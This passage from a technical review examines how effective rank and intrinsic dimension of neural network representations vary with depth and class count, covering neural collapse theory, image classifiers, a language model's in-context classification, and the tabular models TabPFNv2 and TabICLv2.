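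They also found low ranks in trained networks. With strong weight decay on CIFAR-10, the effective ranks of the last five layers were 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73, all below the 10 that full collapse would give. Small weight decay, a low learning rate or a wide network tended to produce higher ranks, often with full collapse, even where full collapse wasn't the best solution.

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the objection to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In principle, two directions are enough for any number of classes. If each class has its own point on a circle, and the score for a class is the dot product with its point, then every point scores highest for its own class. In very deep versions of their model with sufficiently weak weight decay, at most two singular values of the best solution's output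 remain significant. Garrod and Keating also offered a reason why training so often ends in full collapse anyway. Gradient descent can still get stuck there, and in wide networks the set of weights that produce collapse has more dimensions than the set for any lower-rank solution.

In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) removed weight decay and found that depth alone still favours low rank. Multiplying several matrices together shrinks the result less if each concentrates its size in a few directions. With ten classes, three layers of weights and the same overall weight size, a solution with two equal directions gives an output about ten times as large as full collapse does. Larger outputs make predictions more confident and lower the loss. As depth goes to infinity, the best arrangement (among a restricted set of symmetric ones) is a regular polygon with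 one corner per class. The class means then have an effective rank of 2 for any number of classes above two.

Garrod and colleagues proved that in very wide networks with random starting weights, training initially moves the outputs towards a simplex, which makes full collapse a more likely end point. In image classifiers, the effective rank of the mean outputs was about C − 1 when the final part of the network had one layer, and fell as they added more layers.

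All three papers model the final layers as a plain stack, in which each layer replaces the output of the one before. Most modern networks instead use residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) shows that residual connections can reverse the conclusion, because they let a network split a change into many small steps. Multiplying a number by e^a over L layers requires a weight of only about a/L in each layer, so the sum of squared weights is about a²/L, which approaches zero as L grows. The penalty on the intermediate layers then no longer favours low rank, and the best solutions approach full collapse as the network gets deeper.

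This reply assumes balanced classes, and with fixed weight decay it covers only blocks with one linear layer. Standard transformer blocks have two linear layers in their feed-forward part, and for these the proof requires the weight decay to weaken as depth increases. Súkeník and colleagues know of a dataset on which such networks don't reach collapse with fixed weight decay, and the general case is open.

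These theorems also concern networks trained on one fixed set of classes, whereas a tabular foundation model is trained once and then applied to tables with new classes. Its class means can still span at most C − 1 directions after centring, however it was trained, but the theorems don't predict how many of those directions it will use.

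## What do image classifiers and language models show about rank and class count?

Researchers first measured how the dimension of hidden representations changes with depth in image classifiers, and only later asked how the number of classes affects it. Few experiments have changed the number of classes directly, and most compare datasets that also differ in other ways.

### Profiles that rise and then fall

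In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied the two-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The estimate typically rose in the early layers and then fell steadily towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120 dimensions, a fifth to two fifths of the way through the network.

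Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of one class at a time, using 500 images from each of seven classes, and averaged the results, so these profiles don't measure how class means spread out. For the last hidden layer, they also pooled about 2,000 images from all the classes, and the estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on test images (r = 0.94 between dimension and error rate).

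One argument links the low dimension of the output layer to class count. If each of d coordinates takes one of two values, there are only 2^d distinct codes, so 1,000 classes need a d of about 10. Doubling the number of classes would then add only one dimension, whereas in a simplex it roughly doubles the number of directions. The limit applies only to two-valued codes, not to classes spaced along a line.

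Measures based on variance gave much higher values than the intrinsic dimension. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it took about 200 directions to cover 90% of the variance, while the intrinsic dimension was about 18, which suggests that the activations lie on a curved surface. In a network with random weights, the 90% count changed across layers in much the same way as in the trained network, but the intrinsic dimension stayed nearly flat. Effective rank uses the same kind of spectrum as the 90% count, so its changes across layers may also come partly from the architecture rather than training.

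Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, measured effective rank under the name "effective dimension". They trained ResNet-56 on several sets of small images. On ordinary datasets, effective rank rose through most of the network and fell only near the output. They thought the fall was most probably due to CIFAR-10 having ten classes, because the network has to combine its features into ten scores. They reported a much smaller dip for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but the graph they cited for this plots a different measure, the entropy of the pattern of active and inactive units.

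The link between effective rank and class count is also less direct because each row of the activation matrix is one position in one image. Effective rank therefore describes the variety of small patches, while a class label applies to a whole image. The number of columns also grows from 16 to 32 to 64 through the network, which raises the maximum possible effective rank.

Both teams also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The number of classes stayed at ten, but the profiles changed. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Ansuini and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension grew in the second half of the layers instead of falling. Janik and Witaszczyk found a high effective rank in the last block of the three networks that memorised the labels, and a much lower one in the two that failed to.

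### Does rank have to fall with depth?

*Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proved that the rank of the Jacobian can never rise from one layer to the next. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how strongly each unit responds to a tiny change in each value of the network's input. Its rank is the number of independent ways tiny changes to the input can move the layer's activations.

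The rank of the Jacobian from the input to a layer cannot increase with depth. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of two successive stages is the product of their separate Jacobians, and the rank of a product never exceeds the rank of either factor. If two different changes to an image have the same effect on an early layer, they have the same effect on every later one. The true intrinsic dimension of the activations therefore cannot rise either, provided the inputs lie on a smooth surface.

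Feng and colleagues found that this rank fell with depth in all six ImageNet networks they tested. They measured it using changes to a small patch at the centre of each image. They also proved that in an idealised network with random Gaussian Jacobians, the numerical rank of the overall Jacobian drops to 1 as layers are added. Depth alone can therefore reduce this kind of rank, whatever the number of classes.

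Effective rank can still rise, because it depends on how evenly the variance is spread across directions. Suppose a layer's activations vary in two directions, with variances of 100 and 1, giving an effective rank of 1.06. If the next layer stretches the weaker direction tenfold, the variances become equal and the effective rank rises to 2, while the Jacobian can have a rank of 2 at both layers. Bending the data can also raise the effective rank. A layer that maps each point x on a line to (x, x²) produces a curve that spans two directions, so even the ordinary rank of the activation matrix rises from 1 to 2.

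The early rise in intrinsic dimension in real networks is probably compatible with the theorem, because an estimate from a finite sample misses directions with too little variation. Ansuini and colleagues showed how this can happen by adding a random amount of brightness to each image of a digit. The images still differed in all the ways they had before, but the new variation was so large that the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3. In a network trained on these images, the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell. It presumably rose because the early layers reduced the variation in brightness, so the other differences affected the estimate again.

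Feng and colleagues also measured the smallest number of principal directions in the final layer that preserved 95% of a network's accuracy. With 1,000 classes, the six networks needed between 109 and 344. ResNet-50 needed 131 of its 2,048, far fewer than the 999 directions of a full simplex.

With so few directions, the classes cannot all have independent scores. The researchers looked for classes whose score, across all images, was close to a fixed weighted sum of a few other classes' scores. In ResNet-50, the score for "hamster" was roughly 0.51 times the score for "broccoli", plus 0.42 times "guinea pig" and smaller amounts of "mousetrap", "weasel" and "Angora rabbit". In GluMixer-24, the score for "junco" (a small bird) was about −0.92 times the score for "triumphal arch". They called this an independence deficit, meaning that some classes lack representations of their own.

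GluMixer-24's final layer has 384 units, so at least 616 of its 1,000 class scores must be weighted sums of the others. Surprisingly, one or a few unrelated classes can be enough for such a sum. The network still classified 76% of the junco images correctly, so a class can be recognisable without having its own direction.

### The tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) compares rank with class separation at each layer and finds that deep image classifiers split into two parts. The first, the extractor, makes the classes linearly separable. The second, the tunnel, compresses the representations while adding little accuracy.

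The researchers trained plain fully connected networks, VGG networks and ResNets on three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images. CINIC-10 combines the CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs in the same ten classes. The tunnel starts at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95% (or sometimes 98%) of the network's final accuracy. The researchers also computed numerical rank by counting the directions whose variance exceeds a thousandth of the largest.

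On CIFAR-10, the tunnel started at layer 4 of a 13-layer fully connected network, layer 7 of VGG-19 and layer 20 of ResNet-34. Making the fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel. In the fully connected and VGG networks, numerical rank fell to about ten in the tunnel, matching the number of classes, although the effective rank could have been quite different. ResNet-34 had a higher numerical rank, with a spike at layer 29. In VGG-19, inputs moved closer to their class means through the tunnel while the means moved apart, as in neural collapse.

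The rank fell very early in training. Masarczyk and colleagues tracked every layer of VGG-19 over its first 75 training steps on CIFAR-10. In those steps, the numerical rank of the deeper layers collapsed to roughly the number of classes, and it stayed there until the end. At 128 images per step, 75 steps cover 9,600 images, less than a fifth of one pass through the training set, while the full training took 160 passes. So the low rank does not depend on the prolonged training that Papyan and colleagues used to produce neural collapse.

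The training signal may be one reason. With cross-entropy loss, the correction to the last hidden layer is a sum of the ten classes' weight vectors, each weighted by that class's output error. The ten errors add up to zero, so at any step the corrections for all the images span at most nine dimensions. This might push the layer towards a rank close to the class count before the network has learned to classify well, but Masarczyk and colleagues left the cause open.

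### Changing the number of classes

Masarczyk and colleagues then varied class count directly by training on 30%, 50% or all of the classes in each dataset. They kept the number of training steps the same within each row of the table, which lists the layer where the tunnel started.

| Network | Dataset (all classes) | 30% of classes | 50% of classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 (10) | 6 | 7 | 7 |
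| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 (10) | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 (100) | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 (10) | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 (10) | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 (100) | 30 | 30 | 31 |

In every row the tunnel started later with all the classes than with 30% of them, but most of the shifts are only one or two layers. Elsewhere, the paper reports starting layers that differ from the table's by up to two for the same network, dataset and 95% threshold. For ResNet-34 on all of CIFAR-100, for example, it gives layer 29. Only the shift from layer 9 to layer 17 on CINIC-10 is clearly larger than these discrepancies.

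In ResNet-34, the start of the tunnel differed more between datasets than between class counts within CIFAR-100. The tunnel started at layer 21 with ten CIFAR-10 classes and at layer 30 with thirty CIFAR-100 classes, but increasing from thirty to all 100 CIFAR-100 classes moved it by only one layer. CIFAR-100 requires finer distinctions, so task difficulty could account for much of the gap between datasets.

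Removing classes also removes training images. CINIC-10 helps separate the two effects because it has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more images. Masarczyk and colleagues concluded that the number of images does not affect the tunnel's length. The VGG-19 results fit this conclusion, since the tunnel started at layer 7 on both datasets, but in ResNet-34 it started at layer 17 on CINIC-10 and layer 21 on CIFAR-10.

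Another comparison uses three CIFAR-10 classes and thirty CIFAR-100 classes. Both sets have 15,000 training images, assuming the subsets keep every image of the chosen classes. In VGG-19, the tunnel started at layer 6 with three classes and layer 8 with thirty. In ResNet-34, it started at layer 19 with three classes and layer 30 with thirty. The number of images cannot explain these differences, but the finer distinctions in CIFAR-100 could.

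All these starting points come from probe accuracy, so they show where further layers stop helping much with classification, but not how far rank falls afterwards. A transplant experiment gives better evidence of how far rank falls. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on one group of CIFAR-10 classes and then on the rest, and combined the extractor from one training stage with the tunnel from the other.

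With five classes in each group, the tunnels were interchangeable. The first extractor scored 92.0% on its own task with its original tunnel and 92.5% with the other. With unequal groups, such as seven classes and three, the tunnel trained on more classes worked for both tasks, while the one trained on fewer did poorly on the larger task. This is consistent with a tunnel preserving only about as many directions as its own classes require.

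The lost directions can matter for other tasks. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of probes trained to distinguish ten CIFAR-100 classes fell across the tunnel's layers, along with numerical rank.

### Two classes, different dimensions

Hidden representations can differ widely in intrinsic dimension even when the number of classes is the same. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six networks on two-class tasks from 11 datasets, using training sets of equal size. The average peak in intrinsic dimension ranged from 6 for prostate scans to 39 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. This peak was roughly twice the intrinsic dimension of the input images, and the two were strongly correlated across datasets (r = 0.89). Input complexity therefore seems to matter a great deal at the peak, although class count could matter more near the output.

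Whittaker, Janik and Oz (2023), in *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence*, found similarly large differences in effective rank, again using matrices with one row per image position. Networks that distinguished cats from dogs had much higher effective rank than networks that distinguished turbulent from chaotic fluid flows. Whittaker and colleagues also ran the same flow images through ResNet-18 with three sets of weights and measured effective rank at four successive stages.

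| Weights | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on turbulence and chaos (2 classes) | 7.5 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Trained on ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 24.4 | 51.3 | 91.3 | 42.1 |
| Random | 18.3 | 36 | 50 | 44.4 |

At stage 4, the random network had an effective rank of 44.4 without having learned any classes, so a high value does not require training on 1,000 classes. Training on an easy two-class task lowered the value. The large difference between the first two rows therefore does not by itself show a large effect of class count. At stage 3, the ImageNet network's effective rank was well above the random network's, which could reflect its many classes or the variety of its training images.

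### Removing directions from a language model

A language model can perform different text classification tasks without changing its weights, using labels given in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave Llama2-70B eight labelled examples followed by a text to classify.

At each layer, the researchers collected the activations at the last token of many prompts and centred them. They kept only the few principal directions with the most variance, added the mean back and passed the result directly to the model's readout. Keeping ten directions raised accuracy by more than 10% in some layers, so the discarded directions had been lowering it.

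Yang and colleagues then kept only five, two or one of the directions. On tasks with two labels, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, keeping a single direction often preserved accuracy and sometimes improved it. With three labels, keeping one or two directions could lower accuracy in the later layers. On TREC, which sorts questions into six types, keeping one or two lowered accuracy at every layer. They concluded that tasks with more labels need representations with more dimensions.

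The pattern broadly fits the C − 1 limit, under which the class means span at most one direction for two labels, two for three and five for six. But the limit does not explain why three-label tasks lost accuracy with two directions left. The directions with the most variance may not be the ones that separate the classes. The readout is also fixed and covers the model's whole vocabulary, so accuracy can fall even if a newly trained probe could still separate the classes.

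This experiment directly varied the number of directions but not the number of labels. TREC differs from the film reviews in subject and wording as well as in class count, so a stricter test would use TREC with some of its labels removed. The experiment measures how many directions the readout needs, not how many carry variance. A two-label task could need only one direction even if the representations have a high effective rank.

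Yang and colleagues tracked the participation ratio across layers. With the same model and texts to classify, the ratio rose and then fell when the prompt contained examples, but kept rising when it contained none. These profiles cannot show an effect of class count because the ratio was always calculated for two classes at a time, then averaged across all pairs when a task had more than two labels.

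## How does effective rank vary with depth and class count in tabular foundation models?

Like the language model in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a tabular foundation model learns from examples in its input, without changing its weights. The examples are labelled table rows, called context rows, and the model predicts the labels of the remaining rows, called query rows, in a single pass.

In May 2026, Biloš and colleagues ran three released models on the same collection of tables and compared effective rank with class count for two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2. Effective rank varied with depth in nearly opposite ways in the two models. In most layers of both, tables with more classes had a higher effective rank, but the correlation strengthened towards the output in TabPFNv2 and faded in TabICLv2.

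### Two ways to process a table

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced TabPFNv2 in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* and trained it on about 100 million synthetic tables. To make each table, they drew a random network of causes and effects, fed random noise into it, and used the values at some points as columns and the value at another as the label. They then hid some of the labels and trained the model to predict them.

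TabPFNv2 has a separate list of activations for each cell of the table. Each layer updates these activations in two steps of attention, which mixes information between items using weights computed from the items themselves. One step updates a cell from the other cells in its row, so a patient's blood pressure can be combined with the same patient's age. The other updates it from the other cells in its column, such as other patients' blood pressures. The version that Biloš and colleagues studied has 12 layers, 192 units per cell and 7.24 million parameters.

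TabICLv2 first compresses each row, following the general design that Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabICL*. One network reads each column as a set of values and converts every cell into a vector that reflects the column's distribution. A second network combines the cells of each row into one vector of 512 numbers. The third and largest network has 12 layers, in which the context rows exchange information and the query rows draw on them. This network holds 26.28 million of TabICLv2's 27.55 million parameters, and Biloš and colleagues measured rank in its 12 layers.

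The original TabICL used labels only in the third network. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a learned vector for the row's label to every cell of a context row at the start, so the context rows already carry information about their classes by the first of the 12 measured layers.

These designs make the effective ranks of the two models hard to compare. Each layer of TabICLv2 represents a row as a single vector of 512 numbers. TabPFNv2 represents a row as many cells, so the researcher has to choose one or combine several to get one row of the activation matrix. Biloš and colleagues define the matrix as having n rows and D columns, which doesn't specify how they did this. They probably used the label cell, as they did in another experiment on the final layer. Their table gives TabPFNv2's input an effective rank of 0.00, but the formula's minimum is 1. A zero would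 make sense as a placeholder for a matrix with no variance, which is what the label cells of query rows would give at the input, where they are all blank.

If so, the effective rank of a TabPFNv2 layer describes only a small part of that layer. Other cells can carry information past a layer where the label cell has low rank, and attention can return it to the label cell later. A rise in rank after a bottleneck would then be unsurprising, and it would not conflict with Feng and colleagues' theorem that the rank of the Jacobian cannot rise with depth, because the theorem covers everything one layer passes to the next.

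### The design

The 49 classification datasets have between 150 and 2,000 rows and between 4 and 256 columns. Biloš and colleagues took 42 from the public repository OpenML and three from the software library scikit-learn, and generated four themselves. About half have two classes, and eight have ten, which is the maximum both in these datasets and in TabICLv2's training tables.

For the real datasets, the researchers used 80% of the rows as context and 20% as queries, with the same class proportions in both parts. They repeated the measurements with five random seeds. At every layer they centred the activations and computed the participation ratio, the effective rank from variance shares, and the intrinsic dimension by the two-neighbour method. They averaged over seeds within each dataset and then over datasets, so a table with 150 rows counts as much as one with 2,000. For each layer, they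 then calculated the Pearson correlation between class count and effective rank across the datasets.

### Opposite depth profiles

The table shows averages over the datasets, with layers numbered from 0 to 11. The TabICLv2 column combines the averages that Biloš and colleagues give for datasets with few classes and datasets with many, weighted by the number of datasets in each group.

| Layer | TabPFNv2 effective rank | TabPFNv2 participation ratio | TabPFNv2 intrinsic dimension | TabICLv2 effective rank |
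|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4 | 2.53 | 4.62 | 38 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 1.87 | 8.76 | 47 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 1.47 | 4.52 | 52 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 2.01 | 5.87 | 63 |
| 7 | 20.6 | 1.87 | 5.33 | 90 |
| 8 | 16.2 | 1.99 | 4.86 | 78 |
| 9 | 22.8 | 2.80 | 4.41 | 79 |
| 11 | 25.2 | 3.25 | 4.77 | 67 |

In TabPFNv2, effective rank drops from 42.0 to 10.2 between layers 1 and 2, rises to about 20, dips again at layer 8 and ends at 25.2. The participation ratio is low throughout, so a few directions hold much of the variance. The largest share held by any one direction is at least one divided by the participation ratio, so on average a single direction holds at least 68% of the variance at layer 2 and 31% at layer 11. Most of the final effective rank comes from many directions that each hold a smaller share.

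Intrinsic dimension is 4.5 at layer 2 and 4.8 at layer 11, while effective rank more than doubles. The activations spread over more directions without gaining many independent ways to vary locally.

Layer 2 is not especially important, even though its bottleneck is the most striking feature of the profile. When Biloš and colleagues disabled the feed-forward part of layer 2, the accuracy of a retrained linear probe at layer 9 fell by an average of only 0.9 percentage points across 11 datasets. Disabling the feed-forward part of layer 0 lowered accuracy by 48.1 points.

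The bottleneck does not depend on classes either, since it also appears in the separate version of TabPFNv2 for regression, which predicts a number such as a price. On ten regression datasets, that version's effective rank fell from 86.9 at layer 1 to 9.5 at layer 2, then recovered to 38.3 at layer 11.

In TabICLv2, effective rank rises from about 38 at layer 0 to 90 at layer 7, then falls to 67. In the regression version, it rises from 26.1 at layer 0 to 79.2 at layer 7, dips to 68.1 and ends at 100.0, with no comparable final drop. This suggests that the late drop is related to classification, but the evidence is weak because the two versions have different weights and Biloš and colleagues ran them on different tables.

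In the later layers of the regression version of TabICLv2, the participation ratio and effective rank move in opposite directions. The participation ratio peaks at 10.0 in layer 6 and falls to 5.6 by layer 11, while effective rank rises from 74.1 to 100.0.

*When Does Depth Help?* (October 2026) examines TabPFN-3 on 272 classification datasets. TabPFN-3 is in the same family as TabPFNv2, but like TabICLv2, it compresses each row before its main stack, which has 24 layers. Its profile rises early and falls near the output, which is also more like TabICLv2's. The study counted the directions needed for 90% of the variance, so only the shapes of the profiles are comparable. The similarity suggests that the profile depends more on how a model processes rows than on its family. Copies of TabPFN-3 with random weights gave a different profile, so it also depends on training.

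The same study links the late contraction to class separation. It measured the gap between each query row's similarity to the nearest class mean and its similarity to the second nearest. Across 105 datasets with more than two classes, this gap grew most over the last three layers in the datasets where the number of directions shrank most.

### Effective rank and class count

Biloš and colleagues then split the datasets into those with at most three classes and those with at least four. The next table gives the average effective rank for each group and the correlation r between effective rank and the exact class count.

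| Layer | TabPFNv2, ≤3 classes | TabPFNv2, ≥4 classes | TabPFNv2 r | TabICLv2, ≤3 classes | TabICLv2, ≥4 classes | TabICLv2 r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6 | 44.3 | −0.29 | 31.6 | 49.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 34.9 | 53.2 | 0.50 | 38.3 | 59.5 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 9.1 | −0.36 | 42.8 | 65.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 21.0 | 24.9 | 0.33 | 54.1 | 77.7 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 23.5 | 0.44 | 77.6 | 109.0 | 0.46 |
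| 9 | 20.5 | 26.5 | 0.46 | 68.5 | 94.5 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 21.1 | 31.7 | 0.64 | 63.0 | 73.3 | 0.21 |

At TabPFNv2's last layer, the average effective rank is 50% higher in the group of datasets with more classes. Effective rank correlates with class count at r = 0.64, so a linear fit on class count accounts for about 41% of the variation in effective rank between datasets.

With 49 datasets, Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.78 for the correlation. This assumes the datasets are independent draws from one population, which is optimistic for a hand-picked benchmark with several closely related tables. Even so, a correlation of zero is hard to reconcile with the data.

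In TabPFNv2, the correlation is 0.50 at layer 1, −0.36 at layer 2 and −0.26 at layer 3, and positive from layer 4 onwards. Biloš and colleagues call the negative value at layer 2 an artefact of the input projection, but do not test this. The difference between the groups at that layer is small (10.9 against 9.1). The correlation's p-value of 0.012 would be good evidence from a single test, but it is weaker evidence among 24 correlations (12 layers in each of two models). A simple correction for that many tests requires a p-value below about 0.002, which the final-layer correlation meets easily but the layer 2 correlation does not.

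TabICLv2 shows the reverse trend. Its correlation between effective rank and class count falls from about 0.5 in the first few layers to 0.21 (approximate interval −0.08 to 0.46) at the last. The early correlation may come from the labels. Context rows carry learned vectors for their labels, so a table with C classes starts with up to C − 1 extra directions of variation, whatever its columns contain. This would affect the measured rank if the activation matrix included context rows, and Biloš and colleagues say they inspected the activations of both context and query rows.

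At the end, the gap between the groups is about as large in TabICLv2 (10.3) as in TabPFNv2 (10.6), even though the correlation in TabICLv2 is weak. The datasets must be more scattered around the trend in TabICLv2, which lowers the correlation.

The gap in effective rank between tables with many classes and tables with few narrows from 31.4 at layer 7 to 10.3 at layer 11, which is harder to explain. Over these layers, effective rank falls by 33% in tables with many classes and by 19% in tables with few. If the between-class share of the variance rose equally in all tables, we would expect effective rank to fall more in tables with few classes, because the class means of a two-class table can differ along only one direction. One possibility, which effective rank alone cannot confirm, is that the classes in the many-class tables are easier to tell apart, so their between-class share rises more.

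The averages for TabPFNv2's last layer are equally ambiguous. The mean class count is about 2.2 in one group and 7.4 in the other, so the class means can span about 1.2 and 6.4 directions on average. We can treat each group as one typical dataset and apply the formula for a spectrum with separate between-class and within-class directions. If 24% of the variance is between classes and the within-class part has an effective rank of 25.5, the formula gives exactly the observed values, 21.1 for the first group and 31.7 for the second. But the same values would also arise with almost no between-class variance, if the within-class variation had an effective rank of 21.1 in one group and 31.7 in the other. The extra classes raise the rank directly in the first explanation, while in the second the tables with more classes happen to vary in more ways.

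Biloš and colleagues interpret the correlation as TabPFNv2 using more directions when it has more classes to distinguish. That is plausible, but the regression results show how much effective rank can vary for other reasons. The regression datasets have no classes, yet their average effective rank at the last layer of TabPFNv2's regression version is 38.3, higher than in either classification group. The standard deviation across the ten datasets is 15.7, which is larger than the gap of 10.6 between tables with few and many classes.

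### A discrepancy at the first layer

The group averages, weighted by group size, should equal the overall averages. For TabPFNv2 they do at every layer but one, if the groups contain 30 and 19 datasets. The paper's list of datasets implies 31 and 18, apparently because it gives two classes for a table of steel-plate faults that the paper elsewhere treats as having seven. The paper also gives the final-layer average for tables with few classes as 21.1 in one appendix and 21.6 in another, but only 21.1 is consistent with the overall average.

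The exception is layer 0, where the group averages of 55.6 and 44.3 imply an overall average of about 51, but the depth profile gives 40.4. Biloš and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.079 for a correlation of −0.29, whereas a correlation of that size across 49 datasets would have a p-value of about 0.04.

Missing values would explain both the average and the p-value. Suppose the effective rank at layer 0 is available for all 30 datasets with few classes but for only seven of the 19 with many, and the other 12 were counted as zeros in the overall average. That average would then be (30 × 55.6 + 7 × 44.3) / 49 = 40.37, which matches the depth profile exactly. A correlation of −0.29 across 37 datasets would have a p-value of about 0.08, which also matches.

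If this reconstruction is correct, the average effective rank at layer 0 would be about 53 over the 37 datasets with a value, so effective rank would fall from layer 0 to layer 1 instead of rising slightly. The negative correlation at layer 0 would depend on only seven datasets with four or more classes. None of this affects the last layer, where all the figures agree.

### Why "constant low rank" is too strong

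In the caption to the table of correlations, Biloš and colleagues write that the "constant low rank" framing, which they attribute to section 2.2 of their paper, is too strong for TabPFNv2's last layer. Section 2.2 does not contain the phrase and already reports the correlation of 0.64, so the caption probably refers to an earlier draft. The correction is still useful because a reader could easily conclude from the average profile that the rank is constant and low.

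An average profile gives only one number per layer, which may not be typical of individual tables. At the last layer, the average effective rank of 25.2 lies between the averages of two groups, 21.1 and 31.7. A new ten-class table would probably have a rank above 25.2, and a two-class table would probably fall below it. Effective rank also varies with depth, dropping to a quarter of its value between layers 1 and 2 and then more than doubling.

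Whether the effective rank is low depends on the comparison. TabPFNv2's effective rank of 25.2 is 13% of its width of 192 units, and TabICLv2's final effective rank of 67 is also 13% of its width of 512, so the two models finish equally low relative to width. For tables with two or three classes, however, TabPFNv2's average of 21.1 is high compared with the number of directions the class means can span, which is at most two.

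Effective rank also depends on the measure used (the participation ratio of the same activations is only 3.25) and on the number of rows. The smallest tables have 150 rows, of which 30 are queries under the 80/20 split, so their query activations can have an effective rank of at most 29.

TabPFNv2's last layer had an average effective rank of about 25 on these datasets, and the rank tended to be higher for tables with more classes. Even a low rank would not necessarily limit the model's accuracy, because TabPFNv2's predictions depend heavily on its attention weights rather than on the positions of the final activations.

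### Low rank is not representation collapse

Papers on tabular models also discuss "representation collapse", which is a different problem from low rank. The TabICL paper (Qu et al.) uses the term for rows that differ in the input but receive nearly identical representations.

The problem arises because TabICL has no column names and distinguishes columns by their distributions. If two columns have the same distribution, the network that combines a row's cells cannot distinguish which value came from which column. Qu and colleagues found this on a dataset called balance-scale, which records the weight and its distance from the centre on each side of a balance, and whether the balance tips left, tips right or stays level. The four weight and distance columns each take the values 1 to 5 equally often. A balance with a weight of 5 at distance 4 on the left and a weight of 1 at distance 2 on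 the right tips left. Swapping the two sides makes it tip right, but a network that ignores column order gives both rows the same representation.

Biloš and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a model can lose by ignoring column order. Suppose three columns each contain 0 or 1, and the label is the value in the first column. There are eight possible rows. Without column order, the three rows with a single 1 become identical, and so do the three rows with two 1s. In each group, two rows share a label and the third has the other, so the best possible guess gets two right. The rows 000 and 111 remain distinct, so the model can get at most six of the eight rows right, or 75%.

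The same counting argument applies to balance-scale, which contains each of the 625 possible combinations once. A network that ignored column order could classify at most 323 of them correctly, or 52%. TabICL normally avoids collapse with rotary positional embedding, which marks each column's position by rotating the vectors used in attention. When Biloš and colleagues removed it, TabICL's accuracy on balance-scale fell from 98.7% to 49.3%, close to the 52% limit. Across all 49 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points.

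TabICLv2 has two further ways to distinguish columns with the same distribution. First, Qu and colleagues build each column's representation from that column and the ones one and three places further along, wrapping around at the end of the table. Columns with the same distribution then differ because they are grouped with different columns. Second, adding the label vectors at the start helps because two such columns can be related to the labels in different ways. In balance-scale, for example, a heavy weight on either side goes with tipping toward that side.

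As a result, TabICLv2's accuracy barely changed when Biloš and colleagues removed its positional embedding. Collapse appeared only when they also disabled the column groups. Accuracy then fell from 97.8% to 82.3% on balance-scale, and from 99.0% to 48.5% on a synthetic 12-column version, where always guessing the most common class gives about 47%. They concluded that collapse is not a practical concern for the released models they tested.

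Effective rank would be a poor test for this kind of collapse. If column order made no difference, the 625 rows of balance-scale would have only 70 distinct representations, one for each unordered set of four values. But 70 points can span 69 directions, so the effective rank could be as high as 69, well above the 25.2 of TabPFNv2's last layer. Effective rank can also be low when no rows have collapsed together, since 625 distinct points along a line have an effective rank of 1.

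Looking for collapse therefore requires comparing pairs of rows. Biloš and colleagues counted pairs from different classes whose activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99. In one stress test on TabPFNv2, about 20% of the test pairs exceeded this threshold. They judged that this did not harm accuracy, because accuracy stayed at 73% when they removed the model's positional weights. But the proportion of similar pairs was about 20% in both versions, so the comparison shows only that removing the weights made no difference, not what accuracy would have been with fewer similar pairs. Also, if all activations share a large common offset, their cosine similarities can exceed 0.99 even though the differences between them remain large enough to separate the classes.

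## Could something other than class count explain the correlation?

Biloš and colleagues compared different tables rather than varying the number of classes within one table. Their ten-class tables all concern digits and tend to have more rows and columns than their two-class tables. Any of these differences could raise effective rank, so the correlation of 0.64 at TabPFNv2's last layer may not come from class count itself.

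### All the ten-class tables contain digits

The table below groups the 49 datasets by the class counts that Biloš and colleagues list.

| Classes | Datasets | Median rows | Median columns | Datasets with more than 41 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 748 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 to 8 | 16 | 872 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 2,000 | 70 | 6 |

The task in all eight ten-class datasets is to recognise a digit from 0 to 9. Six of them, whose names begin with "mfeat", describe the same 2,000 handwritten digits with different measurements. For example, one uses 240 pixel averages and another uses six features of the digit's shape. The remaining two datasets are semeion, a separate collection of handwritten digits with 256 pixels each, and a dataset whose seven columns represent the segments of an LED display.

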